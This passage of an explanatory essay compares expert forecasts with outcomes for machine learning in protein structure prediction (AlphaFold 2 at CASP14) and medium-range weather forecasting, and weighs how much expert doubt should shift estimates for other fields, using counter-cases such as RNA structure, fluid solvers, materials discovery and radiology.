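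A second training task needed no protein structures. The team hid or changed some of the letters in each alignment and trained the network to restore them, which helped it learn to recognise how positions vary together.

In 2018, AlQuraishi doubted that rapid progress would continue, partly because biologists were not solving new structures at an increasing rate. But the experimental structures used to train AlphaFold 2 had all appeared by 30 April 2018, more than seven months before he wrote, so there were already enough to train a better method. Other researchers later trained an open copy of the network on limited sets of structures, including some with almost no examples of certain common structural elements, and it still generalised remarkably well.

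### What each part contributed

Jumper and colleagues also tested versions of the system with parts removed. The table combines their findings with AlQuraishi's reading of their charts.

| Part removed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| One of two databases rich in environmental DNA | Average GDT lower by 0.4 or 0.7 points |
| Both databases | Average GDT lower by 6.1 points, with changes of 20 or more for a few targets |
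| One of the two kinds of triangle update | Still high, but lower than with both |
| Invariant point attention | Almost unchanged |
| Recycling | Disputed |
| Invariant point attention and recycling | Considerably lower, especially with few related sequences |
| Practice on hidden letters | Much lower for alignments with few sequences |
| Training on the network's own predictions | Considerably lower |
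| Final correction with a force formula | Backbone accuracy unchanged |

Removing one part at a time can understate how much each part matters. Each database seems nearly worthless when it alone is removed, because the other contains most of the data needed for a typical target. Invariant point attention and recycling overlap in a similar way, since both refine a structure the network has already predicted.

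Jumper and colleagues write that recycling contributes markedly to accuracy, but AlQuraishi thought that removing it made almost no difference as long as invariant point attention remained. A commenter on his essay read the same chart as showing a large drop in accuracy.

No single component explains the success. AlQuraishi counted the equivalent of six or seven solid machine learning papers in the design. He thought careful engineering had made brute-force computing unnecessary. The main training took about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips.

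### The results of CASP14

CASP14 ran from May to July 2020 and received 146 entries. The assessors knew the groups only by number, and AlphaFold 2 was group 427. The Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14* (2020), written by a doctoral student who attended the meeting, reports that the assessors judged the targets the hardest to date because they resembled known structures less than those in earlier rounds. Easy targets therefore cannot explain the high scores.

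| Measure | AlphaFold 2 | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Median backbone error | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| Median error for all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |
| GDT_TS on the hardest targets | Usually above 80 | Below 60 |
| Total score relative to other groups | 244.0 | 92.1 |

For comparison, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångström wide. The first two rows come from Jumper and colleagues, and the third from *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) by Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who belonged to the CASP14 assessment team. The totals in the last row, from *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, are sums of Z-scores. A Z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a group's result lies above the average, so the totals measure AlphaFold 2's lead over the other groups, not its accuracy.

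AlphaFold 2's error figures depend on whether the worst-fitting residues are counted. Jumper and colleagues leave out the worst 5 percent. If 95 residues of a 100-residue protein are off by 1 ångström and the other 5 are off by 10, the root-mean-square error is 2.4 ångström with all residues included but 1 ångström without those 5. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020) gives a median backbone error of 1.6 ångström, and leaving out the worst residues probably accounts for most of the gap between that figure and Jumper and colleagues' 0.96.

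AlphaFold 2's median score was high, and only five of its 93 predictions scored below 70. Three of those five proteins were parts of larger complexes, while AlphaFold 2 predicted only single chains. Researchers had measured the other two by nuclear magnetic resonance, which is often used for proteins that may be too flexible to have one well-defined shape. AlphaFold 2 produced the best model for 88 of 97 targets, whereas AlphaFold 1 had done so for about a third of targets in 2018.

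DeepMind's team later tested the network on 3,144 protein chains that were newer than its training data and had no close template in that data. The median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms, higher than in CASP14. This was partly because the team scored whole chains, in which two accurately predicted domains may sit at the wrong angle to each other.

Three experimental groups provided a more practical test. Lupas and colleagues had failed for almost ten years to determine a membrane protein's structure from X-ray data. X-ray measurements record the strength of the scattered waves but not their relative timing, which researchers can recover if they start with a sufficiently accurate model of the protein. AlphaFold 2's model was accurate enough for them to solve the structure readily. The best models from other prediction groups had the right overall fold but too many local errors.

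Henning Tidow's group had also worked on a membrane protein for about two years, and solved its structure within hours using AlphaFold 2's prediction. Osnat Herzberg's group found that the prediction for their protein differed from their own structure in the shape of one residue, checked their data and corrected their mistake. In these cases, the predictions helped to interpret experiments, but the measurements were still needed.

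### How surprising the result was

In 2018, AlQuraishi projected a mean GDT_TS of about 85 in free modelling by 2022, two rounds of CASP later. AlphaFold 2 reached roughly that level in one round, usually scoring above 80 even on the hardest targets. Its median of 92.4 is hard to compare directly with his projection because it includes easier proteins.

AlphaFold 2 was also more accurate in the details than AlQuraishi had expected. He recalls thinking in 2018 that most targets would not score above 90 until the late 2020s, though he had not written this down. He had expected a median backbone error of about 4 ångström by 2022 and thought the second-best group in 2020 was roughly on course for that. His forecast was therefore reasonable for the rest of the field but failed because of DeepMind. After reading DeepMind's full paper, he estimated that academic researchers would have needed at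 least five or six years to match the result.

Both recollections date from after the result, as do most of the other reactions. Lupas and colleagues write that nobody was prepared for AlphaFold 2's performance. John Moult, who has led CASP since 1994, concluded at the end of the meeting that the problem was solved for single chains. His conclusion shows how important he considered the result, but not what he had expected.

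In August 2020, before the announcement, the assessor Nick Grishin said of group 427 that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". The assessors did not yet know who the group was. Lupas and colleagues, who published the remark the following year, had offered their unsolved membrane protein as a target partly because nobody could have cheated on it.

The doctoral student who wrote the Oxford Protein Informatics Group report had chosen structure prediction for his thesis because he, like many others, thought a solution was still several years away. After the meeting, he wondered whether he would have to change topics. His choice is useful evidence of what he expected because he made it before he knew the result and had something to lose if he was wrong.

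### Predicting a structure and explaining folding

Soon after CASP14, scientists began to argue about whether DeepMind had solved the protein folding problem. They disagree partly because people use that name for several tasks, including predicting the shape of a folded protein and explaining how the chain folds into that shape.

AlQuraishi thought AlphaFold 2 could predict the structures of ordinary single protein chains to within 3 or 4 ångström more than 90 percent of the time, provided it had a list of related sequences. He called this a solution because researchers now knew the task was possible and roughly what they needed to handle most remaining cases. That work might still be very hard, but he considered it engineering. He made an exception for the folding process, which he said might take 5, 10 or 100 years to solve.

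Lupas and colleagues also considered the basic prediction task solved for most proteins that fold. They dismissed as semantics the objections that a solution requires understanding or must work from a single sequence. But they pointed out that a protein's sequence also determines how it folds, how it moves and what it binds to, none of which AlphaFold 2 predicted. They therefore called AlphaFold 2 a first step on a new path.

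The objection about understanding matters more for some purposes than others. A biologist who wants to know where a drug might bind needs the folded shape, however the program found it. A biologist studying why a protein sometimes misfolds needs to know the intermediate stages of folding, and a correct final structure may not help much.

It would take separate experimental evidence to show that AlphaFold 2's 192 intermediate structures match a real folding pathway. AlQuraishi says the animation of ORF8 almost resembles a physical simulation of folding but is not one. The network starts with every residue at the same point and lets the chain break, neither of which happens when a real protein folds.

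### What AlphaFold 2 could not do

Many proteins change shape as they work. A transport protein, for example, may open first to one side of a membrane and then to the other. AlphaFold 2 produces a single static structure, as *AlphaFold 2 is here* explains, and its training favours the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. If researchers have mostly crystallised the open form, the network may predict that form even when the closed one matters more.

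CASP still covered alternative protein shapes four years after its organisers had declared structure prediction solved for single chains. *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* (Kryshtafovych, Milostan and colleagues, 2025) lists them among the topics of CASP16, along with complexes of proteins and smaller molecules.

The effects of single mutations are hard to predict from an alignment of related sequences. In an alignment of 1,000 sequences, changing one letter in the target alters only one of the 1,000 entries in that column, and the related sequences still indicate the original shape. In 2020, AlQuraishi called the effect of small sequence changes a key test for AlphaFold 2. Before CASP14, he would have expected it to do badly, but its results made him less sure. CASP14 did not settle the question, because a method can predict the structures of thousands of natural proteins well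 without predicting the effect of changing one residue.

AlphaFold 2 was less accurate for proteins with few known relatives than early impressions suggested. Right after CASP14, AlQuraishi thought that its accuracy hardly depended on the number of related sequences. A larger test by Jumper and colleagues showed that accuracy fell substantially below about 30 sequences, with near-copies adding little to the count. Sequences beyond about 100 brought only small gains.

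AlphaFold 2 loses most of its advantage without related sequences. On the CASP14 targets, its average TM-score was above 0.8 with alignments but only about 0.3 with single sequences, where two other methods did about as badly. Researchers have since developed models that learn from large collections of individual sequences, partly to help with viral proteins, which often have few known relatives.

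AlphaFold 2 was also much weaker on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with different proteins in a complex. This was partly a limit of the task, since the network received only one of the chains. It often did well when several copies of the same chain were wrapped around one another, even though its input did not include the number of copies.

### Which doubts survived

Some of the earlier doubts concerned how accurate any method could soon become, while others applied only to methods that start from physics, so AlphaFold 2 affected them differently.

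| Earlier doubt | Status after AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|
| Models are a long way from the accuracy of X-ray structures | Refuted for most single chains |
| Slow growth in solved structures will hold back progress | Refuted for most single chains |
| Energy functions are too inaccurate | Bypassed |
| There are too many shapes to search | Bypassed |
| Finding the lowest-energy fold is NP-hard in general | Unaffected |
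| Rapid progress needs new concepts | Supported |
| Prediction from a single sequence may be 20 years away | Still open |
| Drug design needs an accuracy of about 1 Å in the binding pocket | Still open |

The doubts about energy functions and search still apply to calculating a structure from physics alone. AlphaFold 2 avoided both problems by learning from solved structures and related sequences, so its success is not evidence that physical simulation has become much easier.

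AlQuraishi was right in 2018 that rapid progress would need new concepts, but they arrived sooner than he expected. AlphaFold 2 introduced several, including the repeated exchange of information between the alignment and the residue pairs.

AlQuraishi also remained doubtful about drug design after CASP14, whose scores did not measure accuracy in binding pockets separately. He still expected drug discovery to rely on experimental structures for longer than most other fields, because it needs very high resolution.

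## What the experts misjudged about readiness

Machine learning overtook the best existing methods sooner than specialists expected in both fields, but the two groups made different mistakes. Most weather scientists who doubted learned models thought neural networks were unlikely ever to match existing methods at medium-range forecasting. Protein scientists already relied on neural networks but underestimated how fast they would improve. Some explanations that work well for the weather scientists' mistake therefore don't help much in understanding the protein scientists' mistake.

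### Small prototypes

Rasp and Thuerey trained each of their 2020 networks for about a day on one gaming graphics card. The models that overtook the IFS used far more computing. Each of Pangu-Weather's four networks, for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, took about 16 days to train on 192 graphics processors, according to Bi, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*.

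The table compares the published training runs. One device-day is one processor running for one day.

| Model | Authors | Training | Device-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasp and Thuerey, 2020 | 2 | One day on one GTX 2080, for each network | 1 |
| Keisler, 2022 | 1 | 5.5 days on one A100 | 5.5 |
| GraphCast, 2022 | 18 | Four weeks on 32 TPU v4 chips | About 900 |
| Pangu-Weather, 2023 | 6 | 16 days on 192 V100s, for each of four networks | About 12,300 |
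| AlphaFold 2, 2021 | 34 | 11 days on 128 TPU v3 cores, for each of five networks | About 1,400 per network |

These processors differ a lot in speed, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful. The figures also exclude the experiments that each team abandoned.

Bi, Xie and colleagues (2022) write in the preprint version of *Pangu-Weather* that the model's accuracy was still rising after 12,300 device-days of training, when they reached their maximum budget of 100 passes through the data. A one-day experiment was therefore a poor guide to what a large network could do. Schultz and colleagues had warned against treating the poor results of simple networks as a reason to dismiss deep learning.

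Keisler's model complicates this explanation. He was its only author, and the final training run cost about $370. His network had 6.7 million weights, roughly as many as Rasp and Thuerey's, but he saw no sign of overfitting, since its errors on new data and training data were indistinguishable. Instead of enlarging the network, he changed the task by giving it a much denser description of the atmosphere and training it on sequences of up to 12 six-hour steps. On a one-degree scale, its forecasts were comparable to those of operational models, though not better than ECMWF's.

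By 2026, Subramanian and colleagues could match GraphCast with about eight device-days of training, helped by several years of published designs. There is strong evidence that the prototypes of 2020 misled people, but a shortage of computing was only part of the reason. An experiment that used little computing but had a different design would have looked much more promising.

The explanation fits proteins badly. Mohammed AlQuraishi extrapolated from AlphaFold 1, the best system at the time, and CASP's organisers had every group's results. The closest parallel is AlQuraishi's own network, RGN, which produced a structure directly instead of searching for one. It did poorly at CASP13 in 2018. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, he attributed this mainly to its not using data on protein positions that mutate together. He had also entered a version trained on old data, and had to alter its predictions because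 CASP's software rejected their impossible angles. Two years later, AlphaFold 2 succeeded with a network that also produced structures directly. AlQuraishi recalls a lot of resistance to direct prediction, but his critics objected to leaving out the search rather than to RGN's scores.

### Teams from outside the field

AlQuraishi estimated that engineering accounted for about half of AlphaFold 1's improvement, which is the best evidence that outsiders mattered. DeepMind had about ten researchers on the problem, most of them machine learning specialists. He estimated that academia had dozens of groups and probably a few hundred researchers working on it. The academic labs employed almost no professional research engineers, who in industry do much of the work of making large training runs succeed.

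He also blamed the way academics shared results. Groups tended to guard their discoveries until each round of CASP was over, so they learned from one another only once every two years. DeepMind's researchers could presumably share results all the time, which let them test and discard ideas quickly.

The figure of one half is a personal judgement, made days after the meeting and before DeepMind published its method. The engineers were also not working alone. AlphaFold 1's adjustment for protein length had a precedent in older protein statistics, and AlQuraishi took the adjustment as a sign that the team understood the field it had entered.

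AlQuraishi's forecast failed because of DeepMind, whose contribution he had treated as possibly a one-off. He also said that he and many colleagues had feared that DeepMind had outsmarted them, felt relieved that its ideas were familiar, and then played down its work a little as incremental and well funded. That reaction could have made a second jump seem less likely, though there is no evidence that it influenced his forecast.

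The evidence is less direct in weather forecasting, because the doubters argued about data, physics and methods and said little about who might build the networks. Schultz and colleagues wrote that the largest neural networks had several million degrees of freedom, comparable to an operational weather model, but OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights in 2019. Unless they meant only networks for weather, large companies were already training networks hundreds of times larger than the paper described.

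Olivetti and Messori (2024), in *Advances and prospects of deep learning for medium-range extreme weather forecasting*, argue that large technology companies played a crucial part by bringing together advanced deep learning, powerful computers and weather specialists, and by drawing more machine learning experts into the field. Author affiliations on two prominent papers are consistent with this. Pangu-Weather's six authors all worked at Huawei Cloud, and GraphCast's 18 all worked at Google, 16 of them in DeepMind. According to *ArchesWeatherGen*, which describes a more recent learned model, developers have also typically adapted their networks from another field, computer vision.

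Alexander Pritzel and Oriol Vinyals worked on both AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast. The two reversals are not independent evidence about outsiders, because the same laboratory did much of the work behind both.

It is harder to show that outsiders were indispensable. Keisler had no large team, although he relied heavily on a published method for simulating physical systems with graph networks. ECMWF caught up quickly once others had shown that the approach worked. According to slides by Chantry (2025), it began prototyping its own learned model, the AIFS, in early 2023, a few months after the Pangu-Weather and GraphCast preprints. Bauer (2024) writes in *What if?* that the AIFS immediately outperformed ECMWF's physics-based model on six-day forecasts of the 500 hPa surface in the northern hemisphere. Specialists could evidently build such a model, so the companies' main advantage may have been their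 willingness to try it at full scale before anyone knew it would work.

### Data and tests that already existed

In 2020, Peter Dueben of ECMWF cited having only about 40 years of data as a reason to doubt learned models. Dueben (2023) said that data was what machine learning for weather and climate needed most, and named ERA5 as the most important source.

A fixed record may limit how accurate a network can become, as Rasp and Thuerey concluded. But a network only has to beat the best current method to be ready, which is possible if the limit is higher than that method's accuracy. Their experiments gave good evidence that a limit existed, but could not show how high it would be for a network with a much finer grid.

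ERA5 was also better training data than one might expect of a record made with the IFS. Dueben warned in the same slides that learned models cannot be better than their training data. That does not limit them to the accuracy of IFS forecasts, because ERA5 also incorporates observations made at the time. Suppose the IFS always forecasts a valley 2 degrees too warm, and data assimilation gives the thermometer three times as much weight as the forecast. The resulting analysis is only half a degree too warm. A network trained on the analyses would learn this smaller error instead of the full 2 degrees it would learn from the forecasts.

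Bauer, who co-authored both the 2018 experiment and ECMWF's roadmap, calls analyses and reanalyses the "new currency" for training machine-learning models. He thinks weather centres are in a powerful position because they know how to make these datasets. The centres had spent decades building the record for other reasons, and the companies could download it.

The companies could also use tests that specialists had designed. Lam and colleagues credit benchmarks such as WeatherBench with helping learned models advance. They chose the quantities for testing GraphCast from ECMWF's scorecard and WeatherBench's 13 pressure levels. An engineer with no training in meteorology could therefore find out which errors mattered and how large they were in the best existing forecasts. Some of those who doubted that learned models would catch up, including Dueben, Rasp and Thuerey, had built WeatherBench.

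The same pattern appears in protein science. AlQuraishi did not expect rapid progress, partly because new structures were becoming available slowly. But Jumper and colleagues write that AlphaFold 2 learned efficiently from the limited data in the Protein Data Bank, and they credit the large, well-curated databases that experimental scientists had assembled. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, also writes that AlphaFold was built on decades of experimental work and on the gradual development of statistical methods inspired by biology.

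AlQuraishi thought DeepMind's results would have been far less convincing without CASP's blind test, but he also blamed its two-year schedule for slowing academic groups down.

This explanation is the best supported in both cases, because scientists in each field had written that the size of the existing record was an obstacle. Good data made a breakthrough possible, but they explain little about its timing. The Protein Data Bank and CASP were both in place during the decade when free-modelling scores hardly rose.

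### Limits that applied to other methods

Tim Palmer's estimate of $10^{30}$ years was sound for matching whole weather maps but did not apply to networks that learn a rule. By 2020 there was already evidence that networks were doing more than matching maps. Using one network for all lead times, Rasp and Thuerey forecast Z500 three days ahead with an error of 284 m² s⁻², compared with 816 for a forecast of the average weather for that week of the year. Lorenz had found only mediocre matches when he searched past maps, and it is hard to see how such matches could produce forecasts that accurate, so the networks must have been learning something more general. Rasp and Thuerey nevertheless cited Palmer's argument as a theoretical reason to expect too little data.

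Rasp and Thuerey's own ceiling was a similar limit, since GraphCast used a different forecasting method and a much finer grid. But they had listed many of the ways their result might fail to generalise, so they were less likely to make this mistake than a reader who saw only their conclusion.

Protein science has more famous limits, such as Levinthal's count of possible shapes and the proofs that finding the lowest-energy fold is hard in general, but the forecasts of slow progress from 2018 and 2019 did not depend on them. AlQuraishi's reasons were the limited supply of structures, the need for new concepts and the chance that DeepMind's gain was a one-off. His point about structures comes closest to a misapplied limit. He was right that waiting would not produce many more of them, but AlphaFold 2 also learned from sequences and from its own confident predictions. The evidence that experts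 misapplied limits is therefore strong for Palmer, moderate for Rasp and Thuerey, and weak for the protein scientists.

### Answers to a broader question

Some of the weather predictions look worse than they were because later writers judged them by a different question. Schultz and colleagues, for example, had said that deep learning needed fundamental breakthroughs before it could replace both the numerical models and data assimilation.

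In their preprint, Bi and colleagues treat this as a claim about what AI needed before it could beat NWP, and reply, "The breakthrough comes much earlier than they thought." The 2023 version in *Nature* makes the same point more mildly. Olivetti and Messori also describe the breakthroughs as necessary before deep learning could compete with physics-based forecasts. But Pangu-Weather starts from an analysis that a physics-based system helped to make, so it could beat the IFS without replacing any of the work that Schultz and colleagues had considered hardest.

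The same defence applies to Dueben's first "unlikely" in 2020, which was about replacing the entire forecast system, and to Palmer's claim that AI would not fully replace NWP. It does not cover Dueben's answer that October, because that answer was about medium-range prediction itself. Nor does it cover Palmer's claim about days 7 to 10 or Rasp and Thuerey's claim about the gap in accuracy, which also concerned the question that GraphCast's results answered.

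The broader question that experts asked explains part of their misjudgment about weather but almost none of it about proteins, because protein scientists did not ask too much. In 2019, CASP's organisers measured models against X-ray structures, a standard that AlphaFold 2 soon roughly met for most single chains. AlQuraishi was unusually careful to separate predicting the overall fold from single-sequence prediction, drug design and the folding process, and he gave much longer or vaguer timescales for the harder tasks.

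### How weather centres plan

In his retrospective, Bauer attributes some of the surprise to how weather centres plan. He writes that recent developments differ strongly from the strategies the centres drew up only a few years earlier. Those strategies usually cover the next 5 to 10 years and are timed to fit large investments such as supercomputers. Shorter-term plans assume steady progress, with a numerical model at the core of daily production.

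The way weather centres buy supercomputers reinforces the habit. According to Bauer, a centre needs at least two years to choose one and then usually keeps it for four years or more, with no way to change the basic design. In his list of machines, ECMWF and the American, Japanese and Korean weather services use conventional processors, while most of Europe's large general-purpose computers also have thousands of graphics processors. The weather centres had plenty of computing power, but little of it suited neural networks.

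Physics-based models had also improved for decades, largely through finer grids, so the obvious next step was an even finer one. Going from 9 km to 1 km means nine times as many points in each horizontal direction and nine times as many time steps. An ensemble would therefore need $9\times9\times9$, or 729, times as much computation. Bauer thinks this is more than weather centres will be able to afford, and in his paper he asks what they should do instead.

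This is good evidence that the institutions had reasons to plan around numerical models, but it does not show that buying supercomputers biased any scientist's prediction, and Bauer does not claim that it did. Some centres were also trying to become more flexible. NOAA and the UK Met Office, for example, arranged to buy computing as a service in 2020 and 2021, though both signed ten-year contracts.

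ECMWF's *The rise of machine learning in weather forecasting* describes the centre's own 2021 roadmap as "trying to do the impossible", because it had to predict the next decade of the field. The roadmap had aimed for at least five applications in operations by the second half of 2023. The same article announces the centre's first operational use of modern machine learning, a network that monitors observations. Learned forecast models arrived much sooner than the roadmap implied, but the monitoring network, one of the supporting uses it had favoured, was only just entering service.

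### Whether the forecasts were reasonable

A forecast can be sensible and still turn out wrong. If one person had given learned models a 10 percent chance of overtaking the IFS by 2023 and another had given them 30 percent, the models' success would favour the second forecast by three to one, but it would not show that the first person had been careless with the evidence. The weather scientists gave no percentages, so their forecasts cannot be compared even in this way.

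The record up to early 2022 partly supports the doubters. The table shows five-day Z500 errors relative to the operational IFS. The tests used different grids and periods, so small differences mean little.

| Model | Error compared with the IFS |
|---|---|
| Weyn, Durran and Caruana, 2020 | 83% larger |
| Rasp and Thuerey, 2020 | 49% larger |
| FourCastNet, February 2022 | 45% larger |
| Pangu-Weather, November 2022 | 11% smaller |

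These scores improved little between 2020 and early 2022, even though FourCastNet used a far finer grid. The gap then closed within nine months. The change looks more gradual in Olivetti and Messori's count of seven groups that have claimed to beat ECMWF's single forecasts since early 2022. But their list includes FourCastNet, as well as Keisler, who reported that his own model was generally worse than ECMWF's.

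Some of the necessary tools were also new. Olivetti and Messori note that when Schultz and colleagues wrote, the standard designs were simple feed-forward, convolutional and recurrent networks. Pangu-Weather's design is based on vision transformers, which appeared in 2020. Someone predicting the field's progress that summer could not have tested one on full-resolution weather maps, although a long-range prediction should have allowed for better designs.

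Protein scientists had an even better excuse, because scores had stayed flat for a decade and then risen over only a few rounds. AlQuraishi still allowed for something like a solution within about five years, and he was off by two or three years on overall folds.

Other evidence made it hard for the doubters to justify ruling out a reversal, though it did not show that one was near. Keisler's preprint, which appeared in the same month as FourCastNet, showed that a learned model could come close to ECMWF's accuracy for a few hundred dollars. Rasp and Thuerey had already found that finer grids improved their forecasts, and had cited research suggesting that larger networks might keep improving even while they overfitted.

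The forecasters' later statements show how far their views moved, but not how confident they had been. Bauer now plans for a future in which learned systems are unbeatable in both data assimilation and forecasting. In later slides, Dueben dates the start of a "machine learning revolution" to 2022 and says models such as the AIFS can beat physics-based ones in both single and ensemble forecasts.

The charitable reading fits Dueben's 2020 view best. He thought success unlikely, but he said the field was moving fast and was very uncertain about the following ten years. It also fits AlQuraishi, who made his timescale conditional on a trend he had good reasons to doubt. It is much harder to apply to Palmer's statement that AI would not "ever compete seriously" at days 7 to 10. A few years of experiments with small networks could support doubts about the near future, but not a prediction without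 a time limit. Palmer still published that wording in April 2022, two months after Keisler's preprint.

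## What the two cases imply for forecasts about other fields

Expert doubts about machine learning in weather forecasting and protein structure prediction are well known because they turned out to be wrong. If learned weather models had stalled in 2021, few people would remember that Tim Palmer had doubted them. Most famous doubts about machine learning will therefore be mistaken ones, even if experts are usually right. So these two cases can't show how often expert doubt is wrong. They do give some information about a narrower question, which the following example illustrates with invented numbers.

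### How much a doubt should change an estimate

Suppose there are 1,000 scientific tasks on which machine learning has not yet overtaken the best existing method, and that it will do so within a few years on 100 of them. Experts publish doubts about 70 of those 100 tasks and about 810 of the other 900. That makes 880 doubted tasks, of which 70 will see a breakthrough. If $B$ stands for a breakthrough soon and $D$ for a published doubt, the chance of a breakthrough on a doubted task is

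$$P(B\mid D)=\frac{0.7\times0.1}{0.7\times0.1+0.9\times0.9}\approx 0.08$$

The experts' doubt should lower a reader's estimate of the chance of a breakthrough only from 10 percent to about 8 percent, because these experts doubt nearly everything. A lack of doubt would be more informative, since 30 of the 120 tasks they did not doubt, or 25 percent, will see a breakthrough.

The next table keeps the starting chance at 10 percent and changes how often experts express doubt.

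| Doubted, among tasks with a breakthrough | Doubted, among the rest | Chance of a breakthrough after a doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.2% |
| 70% | 90% | 8.0% |
| 100% | 90% | 11.0% |
| 70% | 99% | 7.3% |
| 70% | 50% | 13.5% |

The weather and protein cases provide evidence about the left-hand column, since experts had doubted both breakthroughs. If experts doubted only 10 percent of breakthroughs, the chance that they had doubted both of two randomly chosen ones would be 1 in 100, while at 70 percent it would be about half. But these two were not chosen at random. Accounts of failed skepticism tend to leave out breakthroughs that specialists had expected, so even this evidence is weak.

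Both cases ended in a breakthrough, so neither provides evidence about how often experts are skeptical when no breakthrough follows. To estimate that rate, someone would have to count the tasks on which machine learning made no breakthrough and find out what experts had said about each.

The table also shows that the two reversals could prove little about other fields. Even if experts had doubted every past breakthrough, their doubt about a new field would raise the chance of a breakthrough there only from 10 to 11 percent. The starting chance matters much more. A reader might start at 40 percent for a field with a large public record and an accepted test, as weather and protein science had. With the original doubt rates, expert doubt would then lower the chance to 34 percent.

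### Where doubt held up or optimism failed

Four other cases turned out differently, which shows that machine learning has not overtaken established methods everywhere people expected it to. These cases are not a random sample either, so the missing rate can't be estimated from them.

**RNA structure.** RNA is a chain of four kinds of building blocks called nucleotides. Many RNA molecules fold into shapes that determine what they do, so RNA was an obvious problem to try after AlphaFold 2. In 2022, CASP15 included 12 RNA targets. According to *Assessment of three-dimensional RNA structure prediction in CASP15*, 42 groups entered, including many that had never published on RNA but tried deep learning methods new to the field. The best predictions had roughly the right shape for the ten targets that contained only RNA. But *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* (Kretsch,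 Hummer and colleagues, 2025) reports that human experts did better than the deep learning programs in CASP15.

Two years later, CASP16 had 42 targets made of RNA or DNA, and 65 groups took part. Kretsch and colleagues judged the results generally poor. No prediction of a natural RNA with a previously unseen structure had a TM-score above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect fit. Human experts again took the top places. The programs predicted the overall pattern of paired nucleotides accurately but often missed pairs that cross, such as nucleotide 10 with 40 and nucleotide 25 with 60. They also missed many of the contacts that hold distant parts of the molecule together.

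Some targets had good templates, so Kretsch and colleagues compared the best prediction's score for each target with that of the most similar structure released before the deadline. After accounting for these templates, they found no notable gain in accuracy over earlier blind tests. Some results were more hopeful. Automated programs sometimes improved on the best template, and one completely new RNA fold was predicted with roughly the right shape.

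**Fluid equations.** Engineers calculate the flow of air or water by solving partial differential equations, which relate a quantity's changes over time to its variation in space. Many researchers have reported neural networks that solve these equations much faster than standard programs. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 82 papers comparing the two. In 76 of them, the authors claimed that the network did better, but in 60 of those 76 they had compared it with a weak version of the standard program.

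McGreivy and Hakim counted a comparison as fair only if it compared the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time and used a standard program that was efficient for the problem. Suppose a standard program takes 100 seconds to get within 0.1 percent of the right answer, while a network gets within 2 percent in one second. The network looks 100 times faster, but if the program can get within 2 percent in half a second on a coarser grid, it is twice as fast as the network at that accuracy.

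They then repeated ten of the published comparisons using stronger standard programs, which outperformed the networks in seven. One network that its developers had described as up to 1,000 times faster was still 7 times faster, but another went from 24 times faster to 10 times slower.

Failures were also hard to find in the literature. McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 papers that claimed an advantage with 60 others on a technique that researchers know to be slower than standard programs. Of the 76 papers, 80 percent mentioned speed or computing requirements in the abstract, compared with 8 percent of the 60. Such reporting makes it even harder to count the fields where no breakthrough came.

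The review left out weather, so it doesn't contradict GraphCast's results, and it covered papers only up to April 2023. McGreivy and Hakim thought that a network might have an advantage only in speed when solving known equations, because standard programs can usually get closer to the right answer if they run for longer. In weather forecasting, a network can also be more accurate than physics-based models, because those models start from imperfect data and use partly empirical formulas.

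**New materials.** In November 2023, Google DeepMind reported that its GNoME network had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them likely to be stable. In the same month, researchers in Berkeley reported that their robotic laboratory had made more than 40 new compounds in 17 days. Chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the laboratory's data and concluded in 2024 that it had made no new material. They thought that about two thirds of the products were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal. They were disputing the claim of discovery, and their objection does not show that networks are bad at predicting which crystals would be stable. The claim that networks can predict stability is easier to defend.

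**Radiology.** In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Fortune* that Hinton called it "completely obvious" that AI would do a better job within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that none of the other speakers on stage objected.

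The ten years have passed, and hospitals still want radiologists. By 2025, the Mayo Clinic had 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of radiologists to grow 5 percent from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

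Those figures are stronger evidence against Hinton's advice than against his technical claim. A hospital may need more radiologists even if software reads some scans better than they do, because an ageing population needs more scans. In 2025, Hinton said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Because his original forecast had a deadline, it is easier to judge than most of the doubts about weather models.

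| Claim | When people made it | Evidence against it | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning has solved RNA structure | After AlphaFold 2 | Poor results in CASP16 without similar known structures | No clear reversal, though newer methods look promising |
| Networks solve fluid equations far faster than standard programs | 2016 to 2023 | Weak competition in 60 of 76 papers | Unsettled for methods published since April 2023 |
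| AI and robots have made dozens of new materials | November 2023 | A re-examination of the laboratory's data | Disputed |
| AI will do a better job than radiologists within ten years | 2016 | Continued growth in demand for radiologists | Wrong about the profession; employment figures can't settle the claim about images |

### Forecasts of AI progress compared with outcomes

One way to avoid choosing cases by their outcome is to collect many forecasts in advance and later score all of them. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2022 with 169 people. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI and climate change, and others were superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting competitions. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the average probability each group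 had assigned to what actually happened in AI.

| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
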